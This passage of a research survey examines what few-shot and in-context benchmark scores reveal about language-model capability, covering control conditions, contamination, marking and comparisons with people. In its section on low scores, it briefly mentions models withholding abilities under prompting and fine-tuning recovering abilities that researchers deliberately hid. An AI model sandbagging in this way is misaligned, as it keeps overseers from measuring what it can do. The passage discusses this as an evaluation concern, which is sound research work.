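Some designers want examples that are similar to the test item, since those seem most likely to help. Dogan and colleagues compared eight random examples with the eight most similar to the test item, as judged by a program that compares both images and text. Nearly every model did about equally well with either set, which is consistent with the idea that models could learn little from these examples. Similarity could matter much more on a benchmark where the examples do determine what the task is.

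### How long should the context be?

Longer prompts can carry more information, but they also make it harder to use. Wong and colleagues tested this with Gemini 3.1 Pro by sampling the same spectra more finely. The model's scores for whole curves fell steeply and its scores for single values fell little or not at all, although finer sampling would normally help a curve-fitting program. Their standard grid of about 10,000 points was the largest that the models with the smallest context windows could accept, so those models' limits set the standard resolution for every model.

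Length can also distort comparisons within a benchmark. *CL-bench* (Dou, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) tests models on 1,899 tasks using documents that contain knowledge they could not have learned in training, such as the laws of an invented country or the manual of an invented drone system. Ten models from late 2025 and earlier solved 17.2% of the tasks on average, and the best, GPT-5.1, solved 23.7%. On tasks that required finding patterns in data or working within a simulated environment, the average fell to 11.8%. Dou and colleagues conclude that discovering a rule is harder for models than applying a stated one.

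That may well be true, but those tasks also had the longest inputs, averaging 16,700 tokens compared with 8,300 to 12,200 for the other three groups. Dou and colleagues found that every model did worse as inputs grew longer. To separate the two effects, they could compare tasks of equal length, or give the model the same data with the pattern stated in a sentence at the end.

The low scores also owe something to strict marking. A task has 16.6 criteria on average, and the model must meet all of them. If it met each one 92% of the time, independently of the others, it would solve only about a quarter of the tasks:

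$$0.92^{16.6} \approx 0.25$$

In practice, failures tend to cluster in the same tasks, so the true share of criteria met could be lower. Either way, a score of 23.7% doesn't mean that GPT-5.1 learned less than a quarter of the material in the documents.

### Keeping the material new

An in-context benchmark can't show that a model learned a rule from the prompt if the model had already learned it in training. Wong and colleagues can generate new spectra at any time, although anyone else can use their published simulator to train a model. Dou and colleagues had experts invent or alter facts, or choose obscure ones. The experts spent about 20 hours on each document and its tasks.

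The inputs and outputs in MIR-Bench are new, but the functions come from public collections of programming exercises. A model may therefore recognise a familiar exercise from a few examples and recall the solution (task recognition) instead of working out the rule, which is the ability the benchmark is meant to measure.

Hidden tasks can also leak slowly. ARC's organisers used the same 100 private puzzles in four competitions and reported an estimated 10,000 scores on them. A team could learn a little from each score about whether its latest change suited those puzzles. For ARC-AGI-2, *ARC Prize 2025* (2026) describes two hidden sets of 120 puzzles. The organisers use one to test commercial models through their developers' interfaces, which carries some risk of leakage, and keep the other for final competition scores.

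Other researchers can help by not reprinting the questions. *SIEVE* (2026) uses a benchmark about a little-known language but leaves its examples out of the paper for this reason.

### Examples or explanations?

Machine Translation from One Book is a benchmark that tests whether a model can learn Kalamang, a language with almost no presence on the web, from its prompt. According to *Cartridges* (2025), the benchmark supplies a grammar book, a word list and 375 sentences with their translations. Shorter extracts from the book, of about 50,000 and 100,000 tokens, are also available. The model then translates new sentences between Kalamang and English.

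The book contains over a thousand translated sentences, so a model could score well by learning from those and ignoring the grammar. Aycock, Stap and colleagues (2024), in *Can LLMs Really Learn to Translate a Low-Resource Language*, separated the book's translated sentences and words from its explanations. They gave each part to Gemini 1.5 Flash and scored 100 translations by their overlap with reference translations, where a perfect match scores 100.

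| What the model received | English to Kalamang | Kalamang to English |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 11.0 | 12.7 |
| Explanations only | 22.6 | 27.5 |
| Translated examples only | 30.8 | 34.7 |
| Whole book | 34.4 | 34.4 |

Aycock and colleagues conclude that almost all of the improvement comes from the examples, but their figures support a weaker claim. Once the model had the examples, adding the explanations raised the score by 3.6 points for translation into Kalamang and lowered it by 0.3 for translation into English. But explanations alone raised it by 11.6 and 14.8 points compared with giving the model neither, which is at least half of the gain from the whole book. The two parts seem to give the model much of the same information, perhaps because the explanations quote Kalamang words, so each part helps more when the model doesn't already have the other.

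Aycock and colleagues report that the grammatical explanations improve translation into Kalamang by only 0.7 points. That figure matches a comparison with a version of the examples that adds word-by-word grammar notes and scored 33.7. Because those notes also explain grammar, the comparison understates what explanations add to plain examples.

A few-shot prompt of about 800 tokens, made from the same example sentences, scored higher on translation into Kalamang (38.9) than the whole book did at nearly 100,000 tokens (34.4). A designer who wants to measure the use of grammar should choose a task that depends on grammar more directly than translation does. Aycock and colleagues also showed the model pairs of Kalamang sentences, an original and a version with its words in the wrong order, and asked it to pick the original. On this task, a prompt that set out the language's grammatical features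 one by one scored up to 8 points higher than the whole book.

### Control conditions

The Kalamang experiment works because it removes one part of the prompt at a time. A benchmark built around examples needs similar controls, since a score on the full prompt alone cannot show which part the model used.

The simplest control is to remove the examples. Let $s(M, K)$ be model $M$'s score with $K$ examples. The difference $s(M, K) - s(M, 0)$ measures the examples' total contribution, including help with the format of the answer. In CL-bench, a model solved fewer than 1% of the tasks without the documents, so nearly all of its success depended on them. In FewMMBench, the difference for instruction-tuned models was close to zero. Wong and colleagues report no run without solved spectra, so we can't tell how much of the models' scores came from the examples and how much from prior knowledge of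 physics.

Including wrong outputs in the examples tests whether the model uses the link between each input and its output. Yan and colleagues did this in prompts with 64 examples. Accuracy fell only slightly when fewer than one in eight outputs were wrong, and remained decent even when three-quarters were. With only 16 correct examples, a model might find the one rule that fits them and treat the rest as errors. Or it might recognise a well-known exercise and pay little attention to the outputs. Newly written functions would help distinguish these explanations.

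Shuffling the answers is a poor control for the physics questions. It would assign 15.98 electron-volts to a grid whose energies start at 2.5, and the model could see at once that something was wrong. A more useful change would add the same amount $\delta$, say 0.05 electron-volts, to all three example answers, as if the instrument were miscalibrated. If the model answers $\hat{x}$ when the true value is $x_0$, then

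$$f = \frac{\hat{x} - x_0}{\delta}$$

measures how far it follows the examples. A value near 1 means that the model learned the offset from them, and a value near 0 means that it relied on its own idea of a Fermi energy. The method needs questions that the model can already answer accurately, because an error of 0.05 would otherwise hide the effect.

Stating the rule in the prompt helps show whether a model struggles to find the rule or to apply it. For the Fermi energy, the prompt could tell the model to add up the intensities in each row and find the energy at which the total drops by half. If the score rises sharply, the model mainly struggled to work out the method from the examples. If the score hardly changes, the model probably can't carry out the method on a grid of that size. *An Incomplete Loop* (2024) makes a similar comparison for Kalamang, using prompts with no help, a supplied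 grammar sketch, or a hypothesized one.

CL-bench is already close to a test of following stated rules. *Agentic Context Learning with Self-Discovered Specification* (2026) traced about 17,500 requirements in the benchmark's marking criteria back to the task or the document. It found that 71.6% came from explicit statements and only 2.0% from examples that the model had to generalise from. A high score would show that a model can find and follow new rules in a long document, but would be little evidence of whether it can infer rules from examples.

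Yan and colleagues separated finding a rule from applying it in another way, by having models write a program from the examples and running it on a computer. The computer applies the rule without mistakes, so a large improvement would mean that models had found rules they could not apply. With 16 examples, accuracy changed by about 3 points or less for five of the six models and rose by 5.7 points for Mistral Large 2. For most of the models, finding the rule was probably the main difficulty, though a model may grasp a pattern that it can't express as code.

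The table sets out what each control keeps fixed and what it can reveal.

| Control | What stays the same | What a change in the score reveals |
|---|---|---|
| No examples | The instructions and test item | The total contribution of the examples |
| One example repeated | The length of the prompt | The value of having different examples |
| Some answers wrong | The inputs and the form of the answers | Whether the model uses the link between input and answer |
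| Every answer shifted equally | A consistent rule | Whether the model follows the examples over what it learned in training |
| Rule stated in words | The test item | How much difficulty lies in finding the rule |
| Model writes a program | The examples and test item | How much difficulty lies in applying the rule |

Not every control suits every benchmark. Removing the examples from an ARC puzzle leaves nothing to solve, so the score is certain to be near zero and the designer learns nothing from it. Stating the rule would be informative, because a model that still fails has trouble handling the grid. For the physics benchmark, an evaluator could run the same spectra with and without the solved examples, and with and without the stated method. Judging by prompt length, running all four conditions would cost about two and a half times as much as the present test, since the prompts without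 examples are about a quarter as long.

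## What can a few-shot score show about underlying capability, and what can it not?

People take a high few-shot score to mean that a model has an ability, a low score to mean that it lacks it, and a difference between two models' scores to mean that one is more capable. Each conclusion depends on something the score doesn't show, such as whether the questions were new to the model or how hard anyone looked for a better prompt.

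### What it means to have a capability

In *What is it for a Machine Learning Model to Have a Capability?*, Harding and Sharadin draw on the philosophy of human abilities. They start from the view, which they think most researchers hold, that a model can do a task if it reliably succeeds under at least one set of conditions (the prompt, sampling settings and so on). This is close to what Greenblatt and colleagues mean by possessing a capability.

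Harding and Sharadin argue that reliable success on a task isn't enough to show the underlying capability. Suppose Kevin sorts Ming vases from forgeries without a mistake, but only because he has seen them all before and memorised the labels. He can recognise those vases, but he may be unable to detect a forgery he hasn't seen. Similarly, if a prompt tells a model to answer 57 to every question and then asks for 23 + 34, the correct answer is no evidence that the model can add.

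They therefore propose that a model has a capability if, under some set of conditions, it reliably succeeds when it tries. "Trying" doesn't require intentions here. An output counts as an attempt at a task if that is the best explanation of the output. Write $T$ for an attempt, $S$ for success, $B$ for the conditions and $r$ for the reliability one demands. The model has the capability if

$$P(S \mid T, B) \geq r \quad \text{for some } B$$

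To check whether an answer was an attempt at addition, the evaluator changes the input. Replacing 23 with 24 should change the answer, but replacing "+" with "plus" should not. If the prompt dictates the answer 57, the model gives 57 whatever the numbers are, so it wasn't adding. The evaluator discards answers that fail this check and measures how often the rest are right.

The account helps to explain why worked examples can raise a score so much. Leaving lucky successes aside,

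$$s \approx P(T \mid B) \times P(S \mid T, B)$$

A model that attempts the intended task on half the questions, and succeeds on 90% of those, scores 45%. If examples make the task clear enough that it attempts every question, and its success rate holds, it scores 90% without having become any better at the task. Harding and Sharadin suggest that few-shot prompts work partly this way, while chain of thought makes a model more likely to succeed when it attempts the task. But examples can also raise the success rate, by teaching a model a link between inputs and labels that it didn't know.

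Discarding answers can make a model look too good. In the GPQA sample from Hua and colleagues, Gemma-2 got 48% of the questions right under some wordings and wrong under others, so those questions would fail the rewording check. If the model got 45 of every 52 remaining questions right, it would look 87% reliable, even though its answers to nearly half the test depended on the wording. Harding and Sharadin warn against claims based on a narrow range of attempts, so anyone using their method should report how many answers they discarded.

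Harding and Sharadin's definition also has trouble with a model that never tries. If training made it impossible for any prompt to get hate speech out of a model, most people would say the model had lost the ability, but it might still meet the definition because it would succeed if it tried. As a possible fix, they suggest requiring that the model could reach the result through some action it has a reasonable probability of taking.

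### From a high score to having the ability

A high score is good evidence of an ability when the questions are new, the marking is sound and the prompt doesn't solve the task for the model. *From Grind to Grasp* (2026) calls a test sound if every output that passes meets the intended goal. A sound test doesn't rule out memorisation, because a memorised answer can be correct.

Harding and Sharadin cite research showing that GPT-4 had largely memorised the Tübingen cause-effect pairs, a dataset for testing causal reasoning. A simple calculation shows how much this kind of thing can matter. If a model has memorised a share $c$ of the questions and answers a share $a$ of the others correctly, its score is

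$$s = c + (1-c)\,a, \qquad \text{so} \qquad a = \frac{s-c}{1-c}$$

A model that scores 80% on a test would also score 80% on new questions if it has memorised none of the test, but only 60% if it has memorised half. Outsiders rarely know the memorised share, $c$, because most developers of leading models keep their training data private. But they can estimate the model's accuracy on new questions, $a$, directly by writing new questions of the same kind.

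A model can also succeed through a shortcut. BERT, an early language model from Google, did well on tests of whether a conclusion follows from some premises. In a 2019 experiment that Harding and Sharadin describe, McCoy and colleagues showed that three simple rules could largely explain this success, such as accepting a conclusion if it shared enough words with the premises. BERT did worse on examples built to make the rules fail. Copying from the nearest worked example is a similar shortcut in few-shot tests.

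A high score that comes from memorisation can still be useful for some purposes. A model that has memorised the answers to a company's hundred most common customer questions may serve those customers well. The score supports a claim about those questions, but not about customer service in general.

If worked examples supply the method, as the French–English dictionary did for translation, a high score may not show that the model has the underlying capability. Harding and Sharadin think their test of whether a model is trying rules out prompts that let it repeat information back, but that depends on what the evaluator changes. A model that looks words up passes when the French word changes, because it gives a new answer, and when the request is reworded, because it gives the same answer. Changing a dictionary entry would expose the lookup, because the model's answer would change even though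 the question stayed the same.

The same check is harder to apply to worked examples, because the evaluator first has to decide whether the examples are part of the question. On MMLU they aren't, so an answer that changes when someone swaps them for other valid examples is suspect. In an ARC puzzle, the examples define the problem, so the answer should change when they do.

*From Grind to Grasp* distinguishes what a system has stored from assistance, meaning a change in the input that reduces the work needed to reach a target or improves performance for the same work. When few-shot examples provide such assistance, a high score shows that the model can do the task with examples like these. Finding out whether it can do the task without them requires a separate run.

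### Do examples reveal an ability or create one?

Researchers have argued about this since 2022, mainly when discussing so-called emergent abilities. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if larger models have it and smaller ones don't, so that it can't be predicted by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) gives the example of three-digit addition, where accuracy was 1% for a model with 6 billion weights, 8% with 13 billion and 80% with 175 billion. Much of the evidence came from few-shot prompts, so larger models might have gained the abilities or might only have become better at using the examples in the prompt.

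Sheng Lu, Irina Bigoulaeva and colleagues tried to separate these possibilities in *Are Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models just In-Context Learning?* (2023). They tested models from the GPT-3, T5, LLaMA and Falcon families on 22 tasks. Berti and colleagues report that without examples the models did only slightly better than guessing, except on questions about Hindu mythology, which depend on memory, and on a test of the grammar of made-up words. Sheng Lu and colleagues concluded that the apparent reasoning abilities depended on in-context learning, and that instruction tuning improved performance without producing real reasoning.

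*Neither Stochastic Parroting nor AGI* (Bonial, Torgbi and Tayyar Madabushi, 2025) also supports its case with about 1,000 experiments. The tasks that instruction-tuned models solved without examples largely overlapped with those that base models solved with examples. On this view, an instruction does for a tuned model what examples do for a base model.

The poor results without examples are weaker evidence of missing ability than they seem, because a base model may fail when nothing in the prompt tells it what to do. Liu's small base models answered easy questions well without examples when they didn't have to write anything. The overlap between base and tuned models also gives some support to the idea that examples reveal abilities. If a tuned model can solve a task from the instruction alone, the base model probably needed the examples only to identify the task. This argument fails if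 the tuned model practised the same task during instruction tuning.

Berti and colleagues object that the experiments used old models, and cite much higher scores from later ones, such as 87.7% for OpenAI's o3 on GPQA Diamond. That is a good reason not to apply the 2023 numbers to current models. But a higher score doesn't by itself show how a model succeeds, and Sheng Lu and colleagues' explanation is compatible with instruction-tuned models doing well without examples.

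Bigoulaeva, Tayyar Madabushi and Gurevych (2025) followed up the 2023 paper with a larger comparison in *The Inherent Limits of Pretrained LLMs*. All three had worked on the earlier paper, so this isn't an independent check. They instruction-tuned 90 models based on Llama 2 and Mistral and compared them with base models given worked examples. The two kinds of model did well and badly on many of the same tasks, and the correlation was statistically significant. On tasks unlike those in the tuning data, the tuned models solved only those that the base models could also solve with examples.

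A correlation like this would probably appear whichever side was right, because each pair of models shares its original training and some tasks are harder than others for both. The absence of any newly solved task is more informative, but the study used few tasks and models with at most 13 billion weights. Bigoulaeva and colleagues also didn't check whether the models had seen the test questions in training.

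The models showed one direct sign of leaning on familiar cues. Both kinds of model did worse when the labels "Premise" and "Hypothesis" were replaced with "Input 1" and "Input 2", although the task was the same.

Bonial and colleagues, one of whom also worked on both earlier papers, take a position between memorisation and human-like reasoning, arguing that models extrapolate from patterns in their training data and that examples direct a model to the right pattern. Given "1 + 3 = 5; 7 + 12 = 20; 8 + 3 =", a base model answers 12, adding one to the sum as in the examples. Bonial and colleagues say that whoever wrote the examples has done the difficult part by pointing out the generalisation, and the model only has to follow it.

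Some tasks require more of the model than that suggests. An ARC puzzle gives examples of a rule without stating it, and finding the rule is most of the work. It is hard to credit the puzzle's author with the best models' scores of about 98% on ARC-AGI-1. But those scores don't refute Bonial and colleagues, because the public puzzles have been available since 2019 and developers could have trained on many similar ones.

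Bonial and colleagues say that their account would be incomplete if models kept performing well on problems where familiar patterns lead to the wrong answer. Wu and colleagues had earlier come close to testing this by asking models to do arithmetic in base 9, where 7 + 5 is written 13, and other unusual versions of familiar tasks. The models did worse than on the usual versions but better than chance, which suggests that they relied partly on familiar patterns but could do more than repeat them. These models are now old, so the experiments would need repeating on newer ones.

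Part of the dispute goes away once people say which ability they mean. Bonial and colleagues describe models that were told the invented phrase "winking at pringles" means indulging in frivolity, and then understood new sentences containing it. The models couldn't understand the phrase until the prompt supplied its meaning, but they could already learn a phrase from its definition. The examples in a few-shot Kalamang translation test similarly supply vocabulary that a model is unlikely to know. But with film reviews, the examples mostly show a model which of its existing abilities to use.

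An evaluator can test whether a model needed the examples by removing them and describing the task fully in words. If an instruction-tuned model does equally well, its few-shot score mostly reflects an ability it already had. If the score falls sharply, either the examples supplied something the model needed or the description was unclear.

### From a low score to lacking the ability

A low score can come from the marking, the prompt, bad luck or a missing skill that the evaluator didn't mean to test. Ruling out these causes strengthens the conclusion that the model lacks the ability being tested.

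Marking should be complete, which *From Grind to Grasp* defines as passing every output that meets the intended goal. A program that rejects correct answers because of their format is not complete. Even complete marking can hide progress if it is all-or-nothing. If a model gets each token of a five-token answer right with probability $p$, independently, it gets the whole answer right with probability $p^5$. As $p$ rises from 0.6 to 0.8 to 0.95, the score goes from 8% to 33% to 77%, so steady improvement can look like an ability appearing suddenly.

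Schaeffer and colleagues used this argument against emergent abilities, and showed that some sudden jumps became smooth when they gave credit for each correct token. Berti and colleagues reply that counting tokens is a poor way to mark arithmetic, because an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 has only one wrong digit but is off by 7,000. They also point out that some tasks, including a French–English translation test, show jumps even with partial credit. When a single model scores near zero, it is worth looking at its wrong answers before concluding that it has no ability at all.

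Most tasks require abilities other than the one being tested. *Where MLLMs Fail and Why* (2026), a paper on models that handle images as well as text, measures success on a task with nothing supplied, with the correct results of the earlier steps, and with false ones. Suppose a model answers 30% of questions that require reading values off a chart and adding them. If it answers 90% when given the right values, it can add but has trouble reading charts, so the 30% score was poor evidence about its arithmetic.

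Repeated attempts help to rule out bad luck. If a model fails a question $n$ times in a row, the highest success rate $p$ that is still consistent with this at the 95% level satisfies

$$(1-p)^n = 0.05, \qquad \text{so} \qquad p \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

*New Skills or Sharper Primitives?* (2026) uses this rule with 128 attempts and treats a success rate below about 2.3% as effectively zero. That may be reasonable for studying how training changes a model, but it is less reasonable for judging danger. A model that succeeds 2% of the time has an 87% chance of at least one success in 100 independent tries, and one success is enough for a user who can recognise a working answer.

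Researchers also disagree about how often a model must answer a question correctly for the question to count as within its reach. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* (2025) requires the model's success rate on the question to exceed a threshold that is typically between 0.1% and 1%. A question that a model answers correctly 1.5% of the time therefore meets this standard but not the other.

A single average doesn't show whether a model always fails a task or only often fails it. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) separates the two cases by recording how many tasks a model solves on every attempt and how many it solves at least once. The table applies these two counts to two imaginary models that make four attempts at each of ten tasks.

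| Model's results | Average score | Solved every time | Solved at least once |
|---|---|---|---|
| Six tasks solved on all four attempts, four never | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Six tasks solved three times, three solved twice, one never | 60% | 0% | 90% |

One of these models seems unable to do four of the tasks. The other has shown that it can do nine, but it isn't reliable on any of them.

More attempts with the same prompt don't make up for a bad prompt. Let $\pi$ be the probability, before the test, that the model has the ability, and let $m$ be the probability that the evaluator's method would miss it. If a model without the ability always scores low, then after a low score

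$$P(\text{has the ability} \mid \text{low score}) = \frac{m\pi}{m\pi + (1-\pi)}$$

If the odds are even that a model has an ability, and it fails with a fixed prompt that would miss the ability 40% of the time, there is still a 29% chance that the model has it. The chance drops to about 5% if the model fails after a search that would miss the ability only 5% of the time. Nobody knows the miss rate $m$ exactly for a new model, but an evaluator can roughly estimate it by trying the same method on models known to have the ability.

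Fine-tuning can bring out abilities that prompts don't. Harding and Sharadin regard good performance on a task after a small amount of fine-tuning as indirect evidence that the original model already had the ability. They suggest that the compute required could measure how hard the ability is to bring out. A model may withhold an ability under any prompt, but fine-tuning on a few good demonstrations has often recovered abilities that researchers hid on purpose, as in the work of Greenblatt and colleagues.

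A low score is the strongest evidence that a model lacks a capability when several varied prompts, repeated attempts and some fine-tuning have all failed to elicit it, and the same procedure has elicited it in another model.

### From a difference in scores to a difference in ability

When one model outscores another on the same few-shot prompt, the lead shows a difference in ability only if the prompt understates both models' abilities by about the same amount. In Aali and colleagues' tests inside HELM, the amounts often weren't close.

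Harding and Sharadin think that using the same prompt for every model is the wrong way to make a comparison fair. Models differ in design and training, so the same prompt can hold one back more than another. They recommend testing each model under the conditions in which it does best. HELM's designers chose to keep prompts the same, partly because they see prompting as user behaviour. Harding and Sharadin reply that what a model can do is a separate question from what people can do with it.

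Both positions are reasonable for different questions. A company whose staff will all use one standard prompt wants to know which model does best with that prompt. Harding and Sharadin's principle is better for comparing underlying ability, but it doesn't specify when to stop searching for the best conditions.

Even with perfect prompts, which of two models is more able can depend on how many attempts they get. Suppose model A answers half the questions correctly 90% of the time and never answers the others correctly, while model B answers every question correctly 30% of the time. With one attempt at each question, A scores 45% and B scores 30%. With ten independent attempts, A finds a correct answer to 50% of the questions and B to 97%. *Reinforcement Learning vs. Distillation* calls the single-attempt measure accuracy and the many-attempt measure capability. On any one question, the model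 with the better chance in one attempt also has the better chance in ten. The order reverses here only because the scores average over all the questions, and A is better on half of them while B is better on the rest.

### Comparing models with people

People in an experiment usually receive instructions and often some practice. A model tested without examples may receive much less help, so a lower score could be due to the difference in preparation.

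Lampinen's *Can language models handle recursively nested grammatical structures?* (2022) re-examined earlier research that had found language models less reliable than people on sentences with clauses inside other clauses, such as "The dogs that the farmer who the neighbours know feeds are asleep". In that research, only the people had been trained on the task. When Lampinen added a short prompt with examples, large models did better than the people had. Lampinen also reanalysed the human results and found that people may have done no better than chance on the hardest sentences at first.

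The examples may have taught the models a pattern they hadn't known, but practice may have done the same for the people, so a fair comparison should allow both. The models also handled deeper nesting than the people had faced, which makes simple copying less likely. A more serious objection is that the models may have been better prepared, even with equal instructions. A large model is trained on far more text than any person has read, and nobody knows how many similar sentences that text contained. Lampinen's result removes the grounds for saying that people were better at this task, but it doesn't show that models process the sentences as people do.

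A fair comparison between people and machines may also require testing them under different conditions. Harding and Sharadin cite Firestone, who argued this in 2020. On the physics benchmark, a model can read a grid of 10,000 intensities as text. A physicist given the same list of numbers and no way to plot it would probably do badly, but that would be weak evidence of how well the physicist can analyse a spectrum.

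Comparisons with people can also go out of date. Bonial and colleagues cite a test in which children aged 9 to 11 scored 0.82 at spotting a social blunder in a short story, while the best models scored 0.4. Those models were versions of Flan-T5 from 2022, so we can infer very little about current models from the gap. A new comparison could test both children and models with and without a few practice stories. The scores without practice would show how well each can already do the task, and the change with practice would show how quickly each picks it up.

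### What a report needs to state

Bonial and colleagues ask benchmark designers to say whether they want to measure a general ability or competence in a realistic setting. Altered questions that break familiar patterns are suited to measuring general ability, while ordinary test questions are suited to measuring realistic competence, even if memory contributes to the score. Bonial and colleagues also want evaluators to report how much scores vary between wordings instead of giving only the best score.

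| Conclusion | What the report should state |
|---|---|
| The model has the ability | When and where the questions were published; the scores without examples and from simple copying; results on new or altered questions; how many answers the evaluator discarded |
| The model lacks the ability | Every prompt, tool and setting tried, including failures; attempts per question; a sample of rejected answers; any fine-tuning; whether the same method worked on a model known to have the ability |
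| One model is more able than another | The search effort spent on each model; how much each score rose; the margin of error on the difference; scores for one attempt and for several |
| A model is better or worse than people | The instructions, practice, tools and time that each received; who the people were; whether either had met the task before |

Most of this is easy to report because evaluators already have it in their logs. Writing new questions, fine-tuning the model and testing people take more time and money. An evaluator who can't do these can still publish the score, with a claim limited to the model, prompt and questions tested.
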